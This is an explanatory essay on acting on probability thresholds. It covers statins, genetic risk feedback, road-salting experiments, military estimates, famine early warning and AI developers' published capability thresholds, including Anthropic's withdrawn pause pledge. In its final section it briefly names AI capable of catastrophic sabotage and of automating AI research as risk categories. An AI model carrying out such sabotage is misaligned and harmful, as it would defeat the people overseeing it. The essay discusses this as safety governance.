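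Lowering the threshold for statins from 20% to 10% in 2014 also seems to have changed what doctors prescribed. According to an NHS summary of research by Pate and colleagues, the average recorded risk of people starting statins fell from 21.85% before the change to 18.65% after it. The earlier average was so close to 20% that many patients had probably started below the old threshold. Pulse, a magazine for British family doctors, reported that doctors had been highly critical of the new guidance, but it also described a University of Birmingham study of 1.4 million patients that found more people with risks between 10% and 20% starting statins after the change.

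### Genetic risk and everyday habits

A doctor can prescribe a statin in a few minutes, although the patient still has to take it. Quitting smoking or changing a diet takes months of effort, nearly all of it by the patient. Some researchers hoped that a risk estimate based on a person's own DNA would be personal enough to motivate that effort. Others feared that people would think their genes made disease inevitable and stop trying to prevent it.

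*The impact of communicating genetic risks of disease on risk-reducing health behaviour* (Hollands, French and colleagues, 2016) combined 18 trials and found little support for either view. In six trials with 2,663 smokers, the odds ratio for quitting was 0.92 (confidence interval 0.63 to 1.35), where a ratio above 1 would mean more quitting among people given genetic information. In six trials of physical activity, the difference was close to zero. In seven trials of diet, the improvement was 0.12 standard deviations (confidence interval 0.00 to 0.24), which could be a small benefit or none. Depression and anxiety did not increase, though few trials measured them. *The effect of communicating the genetic risk of cardiometabolic disorders*, a separate review that included a further trial of 1,607 people, also found no evidence of improvement in diet or exercise.

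Many of the trials were small or poorly designed. Only four of the 18 had a low risk of bias, and most relied on people's own reports of what they ate or smoked. In ten trials, the two groups differed in more than whether they received genetic information. One trial, for example, gave telephone counselling only to the smokers who learned their genetic risk. Such differences would tend to make the genetic information look more effective than it was, so they can't explain why the average effects were so small.

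A missing recommendation can't explain most of these results. The smokers almost certainly knew already that they should quit, and in several trials both groups received advice on quitting or lifestyle. Quitting is the right choice at any level of genetic risk, so the estimate could not change what smokers should do, as with drug treatment for most patients in REVEAL-HF. Consistent with this, smokers who learned that they carried a risk-raising variant were not clearly more likely to quit than those who learned that they did not (odds ratio 1.26, interval 0.81 to 1.97).

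People may be more likely to act on risk information when the action is taking a pill. In a trial of 162 relatives of people with Alzheimer's disease, those who learned they carried a variant that raises the risk of the disease had 2.6 times the odds of reporting that they took medication to reduce that risk, compared with those who learned they did not carry the variant. But this was the only statistically significant result among six comparisons, so it could easily be due to chance.

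Genetic feedback can also fail to prompt a single step. One large, well-conducted trial offered it with counselling to people who had not followed advice to have bowel cancer screening, and screening did not increase. Another trial combined 36 variants linked to diabetes into one score, an early polygenic score, for overweight patients who could attend a 12-week prevention programme. Hollands and colleagues pooled the two trials and found no effect on attendance. Later polygenic scores combine many more variants and may predict disease better, but that would not make a weekly class easier to attend.

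Doctors could still use genetic risk to decide whom to treat. Hollands and colleagues suggest using it to direct screening, surgery or drugs to people at higher risk, in which case the health service would do most of the work. For diet and smoking, doctors could at most use a cut-off to choose whom to offer help, and the result would depend on how well that help works.

The evidence on other kinds of personal risk information is similar, with one exception. *Can Communicating Personalised Disease Risk Promote Healthy Behaviour Change?* examines nine systematic reviews, none of which concluded that the effects on behaviour were strong or consistent. The exception is telling smokers their "lung age", the age at which an average healthy person would have the same breathing test result. Smokers who learned their lung age along with their test results were 2.12 times as likely to quit as smokers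 in a comparison group (interval 1.24 to 3.62). For smokers who learned only their test results, the ratio was 1.18 (interval 0.77 to 1.81).

A 50-year-old who learns that he has the lungs of a 70-year-old can understand the result without knowing what a normal breathing test looks like. That fits Hsee's hypothesis and suggests that a good reference point can sometimes help even with a difficult habit. But the two intervals overlap, so it is uncertain whether lung age works better than the plain result. Six of the trials that Karmali and colleagues reviewed used a similar "heart age", but the review does not report whether it worked better than a percentage.

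## Probability forecasts in experiments and in disaster relief

Someone deciding whether to salt a road on a winter night can weigh the salt against the damage from an icy road, because both cost a known number of dollars. Psychologists can turn that choice into a game with fixed prices, work out the best decision for every night, and measure how far each player falls short of it. Researchers can't do this in trials with patients. When a woman has a 12% risk of a heart attack, for example, nobody knows exactly how much worse a missed heart attack would be than a needless pill.

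### A game about icy roads

Joslyn and LeClerc (2012), in *Uncertainty Forecasts Improve Weather-Related Decisions and Attenuate the Effects of Forecast Error*, used a game of this kind with psychology students at the University of Washington. LeClerc (2014), in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, describes the experiments in full. Each student ran a road maintenance company for 120 winter nights. Salting the roads cost $1,000. Not salting cost nothing unless the temperature fell to 32°F (0°C) or below, in which case the company paid a $6,000 penalty. The money was virtual, but the researchers paid a few real dollars to students who finished with enough of it.

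With these prices, the cost-loss ratio puts the best cutoff at 1,000/6,000, or 16.7%.

All 304 students saw a forecast of the night's lowest temperature, such as 35°F. One group saw nothing else. Two groups also saw the chance of freezing, one as a percentage and the other as a frequency ("20 out of 100 days like this"). The fourth group saw no probability, but a computer aid recommended salting whenever the chance of freezing was 17% or more. The forecasts were off by an average of about 3°F for half of the nights and about 6.5°F for the other half.

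The table shows how much more the students' decisions cost per night than the best possible decisions, averaged over good and bad luck. It covers students who began with the more accurate forecasts.

| What students saw | Excess cost, accurate forecasts | Excess cost, inaccurate forecasts | Trust in the forecasts (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature only | $140 | $521 | 2.1 |
| Temperature and advice | $127 | $459 | 2.2 |
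| Temperature and percentage | $91 | $355 | 2.6 |
| Temperature and frequency | $89 | $320 | 2.8 |

Students who saw either form of probability made better decisions than those who saw only the temperature, and they trusted the forecasts more. The advice made no clear difference to decisions or trust. This counts against the view that people need to be told what to do, because the advice was correct every night and the students had a financial reason to take it.

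In the inaccurate half of the game, the chance of freezing never fell below 26%, so the best policy was to salt every night. The aid recommended this, but many students ignored it. This was partly understandable, because the chance of freezing averaged 36%, so the roads would stay clear on about two of every three nights when the aid recommended salt.

The probability helped only the students who saw the accurate forecasts first. Among those who saw the inaccurate forecasts first, all four groups did about equally well, even after the forecasts improved. LeClerc found this order effect in the data and then based the main analysis on the half who saw the accurate forecasts first. The students who started with inaccurate forecasts also trusted the accurate ones less, so a probability may be of little use to people who have learned to doubt the forecaster.

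### Using a probability without working out the cutoff

The students knew both costs, but when the researchers asked how they had decided, only two of the 155 who had seen a probability described weighing the cost of salt against the penalty. Some named a cutoff of their own. Among those who saw percentages, these cutoffs averaged 31%, nearly twice the best cutoff.

A cutoff that high leads to too little salting when the chance of freezing is just above 17%. Seeing the percentage made students' decisions worse on nights when the chance was between 17% and 23%. Those who saw it left the roads unsalted 65% of the time, compared with 51% for those who saw only the temperature.

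But mistakes near the cutoff cost little. At a 20% probability, leaving the roads unsalted costs $1,200 on average, which is $200 more than salting them. At 45%, the same mistake costs $1,700. A student who salts from 30% upwards makes only the cheaper mistakes, while a student who can't see the probability also makes some of the expensive ones. People can therefore do well with a probability and no decision rule, provided that the stakes are clear enough for them to judge roughly.

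The consequences of each decision were very clear in this game. The penalty was six times the cost of salt, and both came out of the same balance. The students learned after each decision whether the roads had frozen, and they had no other task. The Utrecht anaesthetists had no agreed way to weigh nausea against drug side effects, waited a year for feedback, and had to monitor an operation while they decided.

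Doctors do well at decisions under uncertainty when a task specifies the costs. In *Understanding clinical and non-clinical decisions under uncertainty*, 345 medical students, residents and faculty members and 117 people without medical training completed a salting task. About half of the participants saw probabilities. The medical participants' decisions cost an average of $1,022, compared with $1,061 for the others. The groups also differed in age and education, so the comparison doesn't show that medical training helped. But the result makes it unlikely that doctors neglect risk scores because they can't make simple decisions under uncertainty.

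### Advice that is often wrong on the night

In a second experiment, with 164 students in the analysis, LeClerc tested whether students ignored the aid because they didn't know where its advice came from. Some read the calculation behind the 17% cutoff. Others read a plain explanation of why following the advice would work better over many nights even though it would often look wrong on a given night. Neither explanation reduced the average cost of decisions or raised trust. The advice did help somewhat on nights close to the cutoff, when students who received it without any explanation made the wrong choice 35% of the time, compared with 41% for students who saw only the temperature.

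False alarms are a likely reason for the weak effect. In the accurate half of the first game, the aid recommended salting on 42 of 60 nights, but the roads froze on only 17 of those. On average, students followed the advice for three nights before abandoning it. Psychologists call this loss of trust the cry wolf effect.

One proposed remedy for false alarms is to issue warnings only at higher probabilities. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, studied false alarms with another version of the game. In LeClerc's account, 354 students each played 60 nights with a penalty of $5,000, which made 20% the best cutoff for salting. The researchers programmed the aid to recommend salting once the chance of freezing reached 10%, 20%, 30% or 40%, and also showed some students the probability. The roads froze on 18 of the 60 nights.

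| Aid recommends salt from | False alarms | Freezes without a warning | Total cost of always following the aid | Average cost per night of students' decisions, advice only | Same, advice and probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 38 | 0 | $56,000 | $1,084 | $1,028 |
| 20% | 29 | 2 | $55,000 | $1,050 | $991 |
| 30% | 18 | 6 | $60,000 | $1,033 | $994 |
| 40% | 8 | 11 | $70,000 | $1,042 | $997 |

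Raising the aid's cutoff from 20% to 40% removes 21 false alarms, which saves $21,000 in salt. It also adds nine missed freezes. Each costs a $5,000 penalty instead of $1,000 for salt, so together they add $36,000. A company that followed the aid would be $15,000 worse off.

Students trusted an aid with fewer false alarms somewhat more, but raising its cutoff from 20% to 30% made no clear difference to their decisions or to how closely they followed the advice. Keeping the 20% cutoff and adding the probability lowered the average cost by $59 a night, and students followed the advice more closely. For forecasters who worry that false alarms will make people ignore warnings, adding the probability is therefore a good alternative to issuing fewer warnings, at least with an audience like this one.

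Being free to ignore the aid also protected students from poor advice. Always following the aid with the 40% cutoff would have cost an average of about $1,138 a night, calculated from the probabilities rather than from what happened on the 60 nights. Students who received that advice without a probability had an average cost of $1,042 a night.

In a third experiment, students who saw a probability and advice together did better than students who saw only the temperature. Neither that experiment nor the one on false alarms had a group that saw only the probability. The two experiments therefore show that adding a probability to advice improves decisions, but not whether advice helps people who already have the probability.

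### All four combinations in one game

Bolton and Katok (2018), in *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, gave players a probability, a recommendation, both or neither. In their first study, 240 students at two American universities played 100 rounds for money. In each round, a player could pay for protection or risk losing 100 tokens. Protection cost 25 tokens for half of the players and 75 for the rest, so the best strategy was to pay when the chance of loss was above 25% or 75%, respectively. All players knew that the chance of loss would average 50% over the game.

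The better format depended on the action the forecast called for. A player who can buy safety for 25 tokens, and knows only that the loss comes half the time, should pay every round. A forecast helps that player when it shows that a particular round is safe enough to gamble. Bolton and Katok found that recommendations were better at keeping players to the action that made sense without a forecast, while probabilities were better at getting them to deviate when they should. Players who received both got most of the benefit of each.

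Bolton and Katok attribute the difference to false alarms. Suppose safety costs 75 tokens and the chance of loss is 80%. If no loss occurs, a player who read only "take the cost" may conclude that the advice was bad, while a player who saw the 80% knows that this happens one time in five. As in LeClerc's experiment, explaining how the recommendations were worked out was a poor substitute for showing the probability.

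The salting game fits this pattern. The roads froze often enough that salting every night cost less than never salting, so salting was the sensible default. On nights just below the 17% cutoff, students who saw the percentage salted needlessly 10% of the time, compared with 30% for those who saw only the temperature. But the students who saw the percentage did poorly on nights just above the cutoff, when they should have salted.

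Doing nothing is usually the sensible habit with disasters, because most places escape them in most years. If Bolton and Katok's result carries over, a bare instruction to act should be least persuasive in this setting. LeClerc reports that 40% of residents disobeyed mandatory orders to evacuate before Hurricane Ike in 2008, despite a warning of "certain death", and that in New York's lowest-lying zone, only a third of the people interviewed for an official report had left before Hurricane Sandy in 2012. Some of those who stayed may have had nowhere to go, and a probability would not have changed that. LeClerc also cites evidence that most people who evacuate unnecessarily will evacuate again, so false alarms do not always destroy trust.

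### Numbers and words in national security

Military and intelligence officials often avoid numerical probabilities. When General Stanley McChrystal recommended sending 40,000 more soldiers to Afghanistan in 2009, he told President Obama that this offered "the best prospect for success", which doesn't indicate how good the prospect was. Defenders of vague language worry that a number makes a guess look scientific, and so makes leaders too willing to act on it.

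In *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) tested that worry with 407 officials on advanced military courses, most of them senior American officers. The main group, 208 people at the National War College, read about a hostage rescue, a drone strike and a plan to aid local forces against insurgents. Half of the versions gave analysts' judgements in words (the hostages were "likely" to be at the suspected site) and half in numbers (a 65% chance). The officials then rated how strongly they supported the action and how strongly they favoured waiting for more information, both on seven-point scales.

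Numbers did not make these officials more willing to act. Their average support was 0.10 points lower with numbers, which could easily be chance. Support changed clearly only in the middle version of the hostage rescue, where the evidence was neither very good nor very bad and support fell by 0.92 points. One clear result among nine scenarios would be weak evidence on its own, but Friedman and colleagues found a similar drop when they gave that version to 199 officials at another institution, Air University, whose support fell from 5.33 with words to 4.52 with numbers. Those officials' wish to wait for more information rose from 3.14 to 4.11. Among 1,458 members of the public who took the survey online, support fell by 0.45 points on average, again with the largest fall in the middle versions.

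The threshold model may explain this. Suppose an officer would approve the rescue only above 70% and takes "likely" to mean about 75%. The officer will support the rescue when the estimate is given as "likely" but oppose it when the same estimate is given as 65%. The wording should therefore matter most when the numerical estimate is close to people's thresholds. This is more plausible for the middle versions than for those where the outlook was plainly good or bad.

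The scenarios were imaginary, and because both groups received an estimate, the experiment doesn't show how having an estimate compares with having none. It does show that a clearer number can change people's minds without a decision rule. It is uncertain whether the extra caution was an improvement. Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that acting on incomplete information is sometimes right, and hostages may not be at the site for long.

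When Friedman and colleagues asked officials and members of the public to judge the chances of various facts and events, those who answered in percentages were more overconfident than those who chose from a list of phrases. The effect was strongest among the least accurate respondents. A leader may therefore read a numerical estimate more carefully even though the estimate itself is worse. This problem may be fairly easy to reduce. In *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think*, a later study of 1,894 national security officials, Friedman (2025) found that two minutes of training significantly improved performance.

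### The warnings before the 2011 famine in Somalia

Donors to the Horn of Africa in 2011 could wait for more information. In August 2010, the Famine Early Warning Systems Network (FEWS NET), which the American government funds, had forecast poor rains. Center for Global Development's *USAID Saw It Coming, but Fighting Famine Is Still Not Easy* (2011) quotes a warning that herding families in south and central Somalia were likely to "become extremely food insecure". According to Bailey's *Famine Early Warning and Early Action* (2012), FEWS NET and a monitoring unit run by the UN's food agency issued 78 bulletins and gave more than 50 briefings to donors and relief agencies between August 2010 and July 2011. FEWS NET's *When early warning is not enough* (2012) mentions a specific famine warning issued in March 2011, four months before the UN declared a famine.

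By 20 July 2011, when the UN declared famine in two regions of Somalia, donors had given $309 million to that year's appeal for the country. By 20 August the total was $625 million, so they gave more in that month than in the previous seven. Bailey found that the earlier warnings had hardly affected what donors gave or what agencies asked for. Inter Press Service's *Another Somalian Famine* (2017) cites an estimate that about 258,000 people died, half of them children under five.

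The warnings included calls for substantial assistance and large-scale contingency planning, so donors can't have held back for lack of advice. But nobody had agreed beforehand how bad a forecast had to be before a donor would pay.

Bailey interviewed 30 people from donors, relief agencies and early-warning organisations to find out why action came so late. If a donor official pays for a crisis that never happens, others can trace the wasted public money, and the mistake can damage the official's career. An official who pays too late faces much less blame. A similar imbalance pushed Kentucky's judges towards acting too often, but it led the donors to wait.

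At relief agencies, staff in the affected countries read the warnings, but headquarters made the decisions, often without a named person in charge or a record of the decision. Some staff passed a warning on by email and considered their duty done. Staff at one agency were slow to raise the alarm because they wrongly thought an emergency response would put them over budget. In Kenya, agencies delayed partly because they hoped the next rains would be better.

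In practice, the declaration of famine worked as a threshold, but it came disastrously late. It is hard to judge how much of the extra money was due to the declaration itself, because conditions were worse by then and news coverage had probably increased too.

A better threshold might not have prevented the famine in Somalia, because money was only one obstacle. The Islamist group al-Shabaab controlled much of the affected area and had banned most large foreign aid organisations. According to Feinstein International Center's *The Somalia Famine of 2011-2012*, legal limits meant to keep aid from terrorists also outweighed humanitarian concerns. ENN's *The 2011 famine in Somalia* lists five conditions for a timely response: presence on the ground, access, funding, capacity and legal protection. None was met, and an automatic payment would have supplied only the funding. Still, accurate warnings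 also failed to bring enough early help to areas that al-Shabaab did not govern, in Kenya and Ethiopia during the same drought and in Niger in 2005.

### Committing to a trigger in advance

Bailey recommended that donors and agencies agree on their response before a crisis and link payments to triggers, which are forecast levels at which the money is released. Under this approach, which relief organisations call forecast-based financing, the parties agree on the forecast level, the sum of money and how the agency will spend it. When the forecast reaches that level, nobody has to launch an appeal or approve a grant.

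Bailey's version has several stages, because early forecasts are the least certain. The first warnings release a small sum for joint planning. The next steps are ones nobody would much regret if the rains came after all, and larger commitments follow as the forecast becomes more certain. One early step is to buy livestock from herders before drought weakens the animals. The herders get a better price than they would later and can use the money to keep the rest of the herd alive.

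The cost-loss ratio gives a trigger for each stage. The figures in this example are invented.

| Step | Cost | Loss prevented if the drought comes | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint planning | $1 million | $20 million | 5% |
| Buying livestock early | $10 million | $50 million | 20% |
| Cash and food for families | $40 million | $80 million | 50% |

If a plan like this had covered Somalia, and FEWS NET had put the chance of severe drought at 10% in August 2010, the agencies would have had planning money 11 months before the famine. A rise to 25% over the winter would have released money for livestock, and a rise to 55% in March would have released the cash. Instead, donors could decide afresh after each bulletin, and they could always wait for the next one.

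This suggests a different explanation for the effect of rules from those in the Kentucky research. A trigger can work because people commit to it before they know which warning they will face. An official deciding about a single season considers one uncertain drought and one budget, while someone setting a trigger has to consider many seasons and can accept that many payments will turn out to be unnecessary.

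The salting game gives a rough estimate of how much people could save by committing to advice in advance. Students who received the aid's advice lost $127 a night relative to the best policy when the forecasts were accurate, and $459 when they were not. The aid recommended the best policy, so a student who committed to following it from the start would have avoided the entire loss. LeClerc didn't offer students that option, and those who gave up on the advice after three nights might have declined it.

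Agreed triggers could speed up disaster payments by committing donors in advance or by protecting officials from blame, and the two effects are hard to separate in practice. A donor official who pays because the forecast has reached an agreed level can point to the agreement, much as a Kentucky judge could point to the legislature. Triggers that officials may override would help distinguish them. If protection from blame matters, these triggers should speed up payment nearly as much as binding ones. If commitment matters, much of the delay should return, because officials would again have to decide after each warning.

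A binding trigger will produce false alarms. If the forecasts are well calibrated, no drought will follow four out of five payments made at exactly 20%. Donors embarrassed by this may decline to renew the fund, or they may raise the trigger and miss more droughts, as the decision aid with the 40% cutoff missed most of the freezes. But a false alarm wastes less money in relief than on the roads, because poor families can use the cash whether or not it rains. Counting that benefit lowers the net cost of acting, which justifies a lower trigger.

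Missed events are harder to deal with. The Feinstein International Center attributes the Somali famine to drought, conflict and a rapid rise in food prices, and a trigger based only on rainfall would not have accounted for the last two. A fund therefore needs a reserve that people can release on their own judgement. People also need a way to stop a payment when the data are wrong, as they were when Allegheny County's software recorded zeros in place of families' histories. Each exception restores some of the discretion that caused the delay.

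Donors may also refuse to bind themselves to a trigger. Bailey expects governments to resist any scheme that takes funding decisions out of politics, because they would lose power. Donor governments withheld money from Somalia partly to keep it from al-Shabaab, so they would have been very unlikely to agree to a trigger that released it regardless.

Triggers are hard to test even where donors accept them, because they usually come with new money. Families who receive cash before a flood will probably eat better than families who receive nothing, whatever prompted the payment. Researchers would have to compare the same sum paid before and after the flood to measure the effect of paying early. Testing the trigger itself would require giving two sets of districts the same forecasts and the same fund, with a fixed trigger in one set and officials' judgement in the other. Severe droughts and floods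 are rare, so a difference in deaths or hunger could take many years to appear. Researchers could measure the number of days between a forecast and the payment to find out much sooner whether the trigger had changed what donors do.

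## How AI developers write thresholds for releasing models

Like donors, companies that train large AI models must make decisions on incomplete evidence. A new model might help a criminal attack a hospital's computers or a terrorist make a weapon, but a company that waits for more evidence may lose customers to a rival. Several developers have therefore published thresholds in advance, along with the safeguards they will apply when a model reaches one. An AI developer typically writes the threshold, runs the tests and stands to lose business if it stops, whereas a relief agency's trigger usually depends on someone else's forecast.

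### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability in a model, such as being able to guide a person with a science degree through making a chemical weapon. A risk threshold is a level of expected harm, stated as likelihood and severity, such as an extra 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an attack that kills a thousand people. Developers can test for a dangerous ability before they release a model. To estimate expected harm, they also need to know how many people would misuse the model, how well the safeguards would work, and whether the police would catch the plotters in time.

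Regulators of older industries often use risk thresholds. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives two examples. On American aircraft, failures that prevent safe flight and landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. For British nuclear plants, a yearly risk of death to a member of the public is "unacceptable" above 1 in 10,000 and "broadly acceptable" below 1 in a million. Koessler and colleagues found no AI company that seemed to have a clear risk threshold. Sixteen companies had promised at a summit in Seoul that year to set thresholds for intolerable risk, but the wording let them define those thresholds by a model's capabilities rather than by the level of risk.

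Doctors face a similar choice. A blood pressure cut-off is easier to apply than a cut-off for the ten-year risk of a heart attack, but blood pressure is only one factor in that risk. Koessler and colleagues think that risk thresholds are better in principle, but that capability thresholds are more reliable for now because estimates of AI risk are so poor. They recommend that companies first decide how much risk is tolerable, use that figure to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding about a model. They want companies to consider the risk figure in these decisions, but not to treat it as decisive.

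The European Union's AI Act uses a cruder measure, the amount of computation used in training, and classifies general-purpose models above 10^25 operations as posing systemic risk. A developer can calculate that number before training starts but can tell little from it about what the model can do. Koessler and colleagues would use it only to choose which models to examine more closely.

### A hypothetical calculation

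The figures in this example are invented. Suppose a regulator will tolerate an extra 1 in 10,000 chance a year that releasing a model leads to a biological attack with mass casualties. The British nuclear limit is the same number, but this event is far worse, so a real regulator might well choose a stricter limit.

Suppose also that two groups a year try to mount such an attack. Without the model, 1% of groups like these could do the technical work. A group that has done it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of going on to obtain the materials, escape detection and carry out the attack. If the model raises the share of technically able groups to c, the extra risk per year is

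2 × (c − 0.01) × 0.001

Setting this equal to 0.0001 gives c = 0.06. The capability threshold is therefore the point at which 6% of such groups could do the technical work with the model's help. A developer could test for this by giving volunteers with science degrees a harmless task of similar difficulty and letting half of them use the model.

Now suppose a new model tests at 26%. The extra risk is 2 × 0.25 × 0.001, or 0.0005, five times the limit. Safeguards that deny help to four out of every five groups would bring it back to the limit of 0.0001. The developer can use this calculation to find both the level at which a model needs safeguards and how effective they must be.

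The weak point is the 1 in 1,000. Attacks of this kind are so rare that nobody could defend that figure to within a factor of ten, and the answer depends heavily on it:

| Chance that a technically able group carries out an attack | Capability threshold |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1.5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 6% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 51% |

At the strictest of these thresholds, the developer would need nearly 8,000 volunteers in each half of the test to reliably distinguish a 1.5% success rate with the model from a 1% success rate without it. At the loosest, it could release a model that helps half of all such groups. Critics of numerical thresholds worry about this kind of false precision. The developer can still use the calculation to see which assumption matters most, and anyone who wants a looser threshold has to name the assumption they would change.

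The regulator's starting figure is also a judgement, and Koessler and colleagues list three trade-offs behind it: how to weigh harms against benefits, how much weight to give the cost of safeguards, and how to deal with uncertainty about all of these. The first corresponds to the ratio of B to H in the medical formula, except that the people who benefit from a model are often not the people it might harm.

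### What the published rules require

The table compares the rules at three leading developers with the European Union's Code of Practice.

| | What the developer assesses | Where the line lies | What follows | Who decides | Who may change the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Dangerous capabilities | "High" and "Critical" levels | Safeguards before release at High, and during development too at Critical | The company, with advice from an internal group | The company |
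| Google DeepMind | Dangerous capabilities | "Critical Capability Levels" | Safeguards, and a safety case before broad release | An internal governance body | The company |
| Anthropic | Capabilities, how heavily people rely on AI, and the pace of AI research | Four thresholds described in words | Planned safeguards and published risk reports, with a promised delay only in some competitive situations | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The board, after consulting an oversight trust |
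| EU Code | Likelihood and severity of each systemic risk | Criteria that each company specifies | A decision on whether to go ahead with development, release or use | The company | The company for its own criteria, but not for the Code |

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* bars the company from releasing a model that reaches the High threshold until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. If a model reaches the Critical threshold, OpenAI must also do this during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. In August 2026, OpenAI disclosed preliminary evidence that its Astra model might be Critical for cybersecurity. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, oversees the framework and recommends safeguards.

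A critic who reviewed the 2025 text in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* could not tell how much assurance from its safeguards against misuse OpenAI would consider sufficient. The critic also found the High level for cyberattacks vague, and worried that a model could give human hackers enormous help well before it automated their work, and so before it reached the High level.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) sets out capability levels at which a model could pose severe risks without further mitigation. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks company terms, says in its summary *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework* that an internal body must approve a safety case before broad release. A safety case is a documented argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In April 2026 Google DeepMind added "Tracked Capability Levels" in some areas.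 A review in the Frontier Risk newsletter, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomed these levels but called the new governance section thin because the framework still relies on internal judgement with little outside accountability.

Anthropic's thresholds are the easiest to compare with the hypothetical calculation. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) covers models that can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use chemical or biological weapons. The policy uses the word "significantly" where the calculation used 6%, so two careful evaluators with the same test results could disagree about whether a model had crossed the threshold.

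A second threshold covers new kinds of weapon. A model crosses it if a well-funded team could use the model for work that would otherwise require recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. The other thresholds cover AI that could carry out catastrophic sabotage and AI that dramatically speeds up research. For each threshold, Anthropic sets out what it plans to do and, separately, what it thinks the whole industry should do. For new kinds of weapon, it recommends that developers protect their models against theft to roughly level 4 on a scale from the research institute RAND. Anthropic itself promises only to extend its existing protections to more uses and to advise policymakers on detecting such threats.

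Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), independent experts appointed by the European Commission, drafted the safety chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. Signing the Code is voluntary, but it gives companies a way to comply with mandatory obligations under the AI Act. The Code comes closer to a risk threshold than the companies' own frameworks do. According to an encyclopedia article, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signatories estimate the likelihood and severity of each systemic risk. They also bring in outside evaluators, unless their model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies or they cannot find a qualified evaluator. They must then determine whether the risk is acceptable and decide whether to proceed. But each company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, so the Code requires a decision rule without supplying the threshold.

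Legal requirements can lead a company to cover more risks. In 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework, saying the risk did not meet its definition of severe harm. The blogger Zvi found this reason unconvincing in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. In 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how it meets Californian and European requirements and includes risk tiers for harmful manipulation.

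### Anthropic's withdrawal of its pledge to pause

Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, was closer to a binding trigger. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. After several revisions, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still opened with a public promise not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

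Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. The current text attributes the change to a collective action problem, because the danger to the public depends on what all developers do. If one company pauses while others carry on with weak protections, the least careful developers set the pace, and the company that paused loses its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

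Anthropic still promises to delay in two cases, both involving models that cross the threshold for automated AI research. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match such a model, it will hold back until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all the competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments, it will delay as needed to meet or exceed their standard. In other circumstances it would "strongly consider" pausing. The old pledge depended on the company's own safeguards, which it could inspect, whereas these promises depend on what competitors have built and how safe it is. Anthropic admits that it will often not have enough information to know whether they apply.

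The argument for the change has some merit. Suppose, as another invented example, that ten developers each add 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of a catastrophe, for a total of 1%. If one of them stops, the total falls only to 0.9%, and it may not fall at all if the others are less careful and take over its customers. But each of the ten can make the same argument, and if they all accept it, the total stays at 1%, even though each might have agreed to stop if the others did.

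Anthropic's policy puts some limits on the use of this argument. If the company considers the industry's risk high and relies partly on comparisons with its rivals to justify going ahead, it must publish an analysis of the competition and of its own efforts to warn the public. If the comparison plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the oversight body in the table, must approve the risk report as well. These steps make it more awkward to proceed, as having to give reasons did for Kentucky's judges, but those who must approve the report are still inside the company or attached to it.

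How much was lost depends on how firm the original pledge was. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Effective Altruism Forum post giving its author's personal views on the update, notes that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if other developers made no similar commitments. According to the post, many readers had mistaken a revisable plan for a binding commitment. Ten months earlier, OpenAI had updated its own framework to allow it to change its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable protections, as *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025) reports.

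### Measuring the pace of AI research

It can be hard to tell whether a developer has met a threshold such as Anthropic's for automated AI research. Anthropic considers this threshold met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if the pace of AI progress has doubled, plausibly in large part because of AI, and the trend seems likely to bring even greater acceleration.

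Doubling the pace of progress means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's illustration, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each triple in a normal year, for a ninefold gain overall. Two such years would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9), so the pace has doubled if that gain comes in one year. Doubling what each researcher gets done is different, since twice the work need not produce twice the progress.

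Anthropic wanted this threshold to capture the start of runaway self-improvement, but concedes that it "has proven difficult to operationalize". In February 2026, under its previous policy, the company concluded that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had not crossed an earlier version of the threshold. But Anthropic (2026) also acknowledged that ruling this out confidently was becoming harder and required more subjective judgements than it would like. It clarified the definition in April and revised it in July. The July text excludes cases where AI only offsets a slowdown from other causes, leaving overall progress constant.

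METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, then reviewed the unredacted version of the company's August risk report. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the public version gave the acceleration as less than a factor of 2, while METR calculated 1.97 from the private figures. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not.

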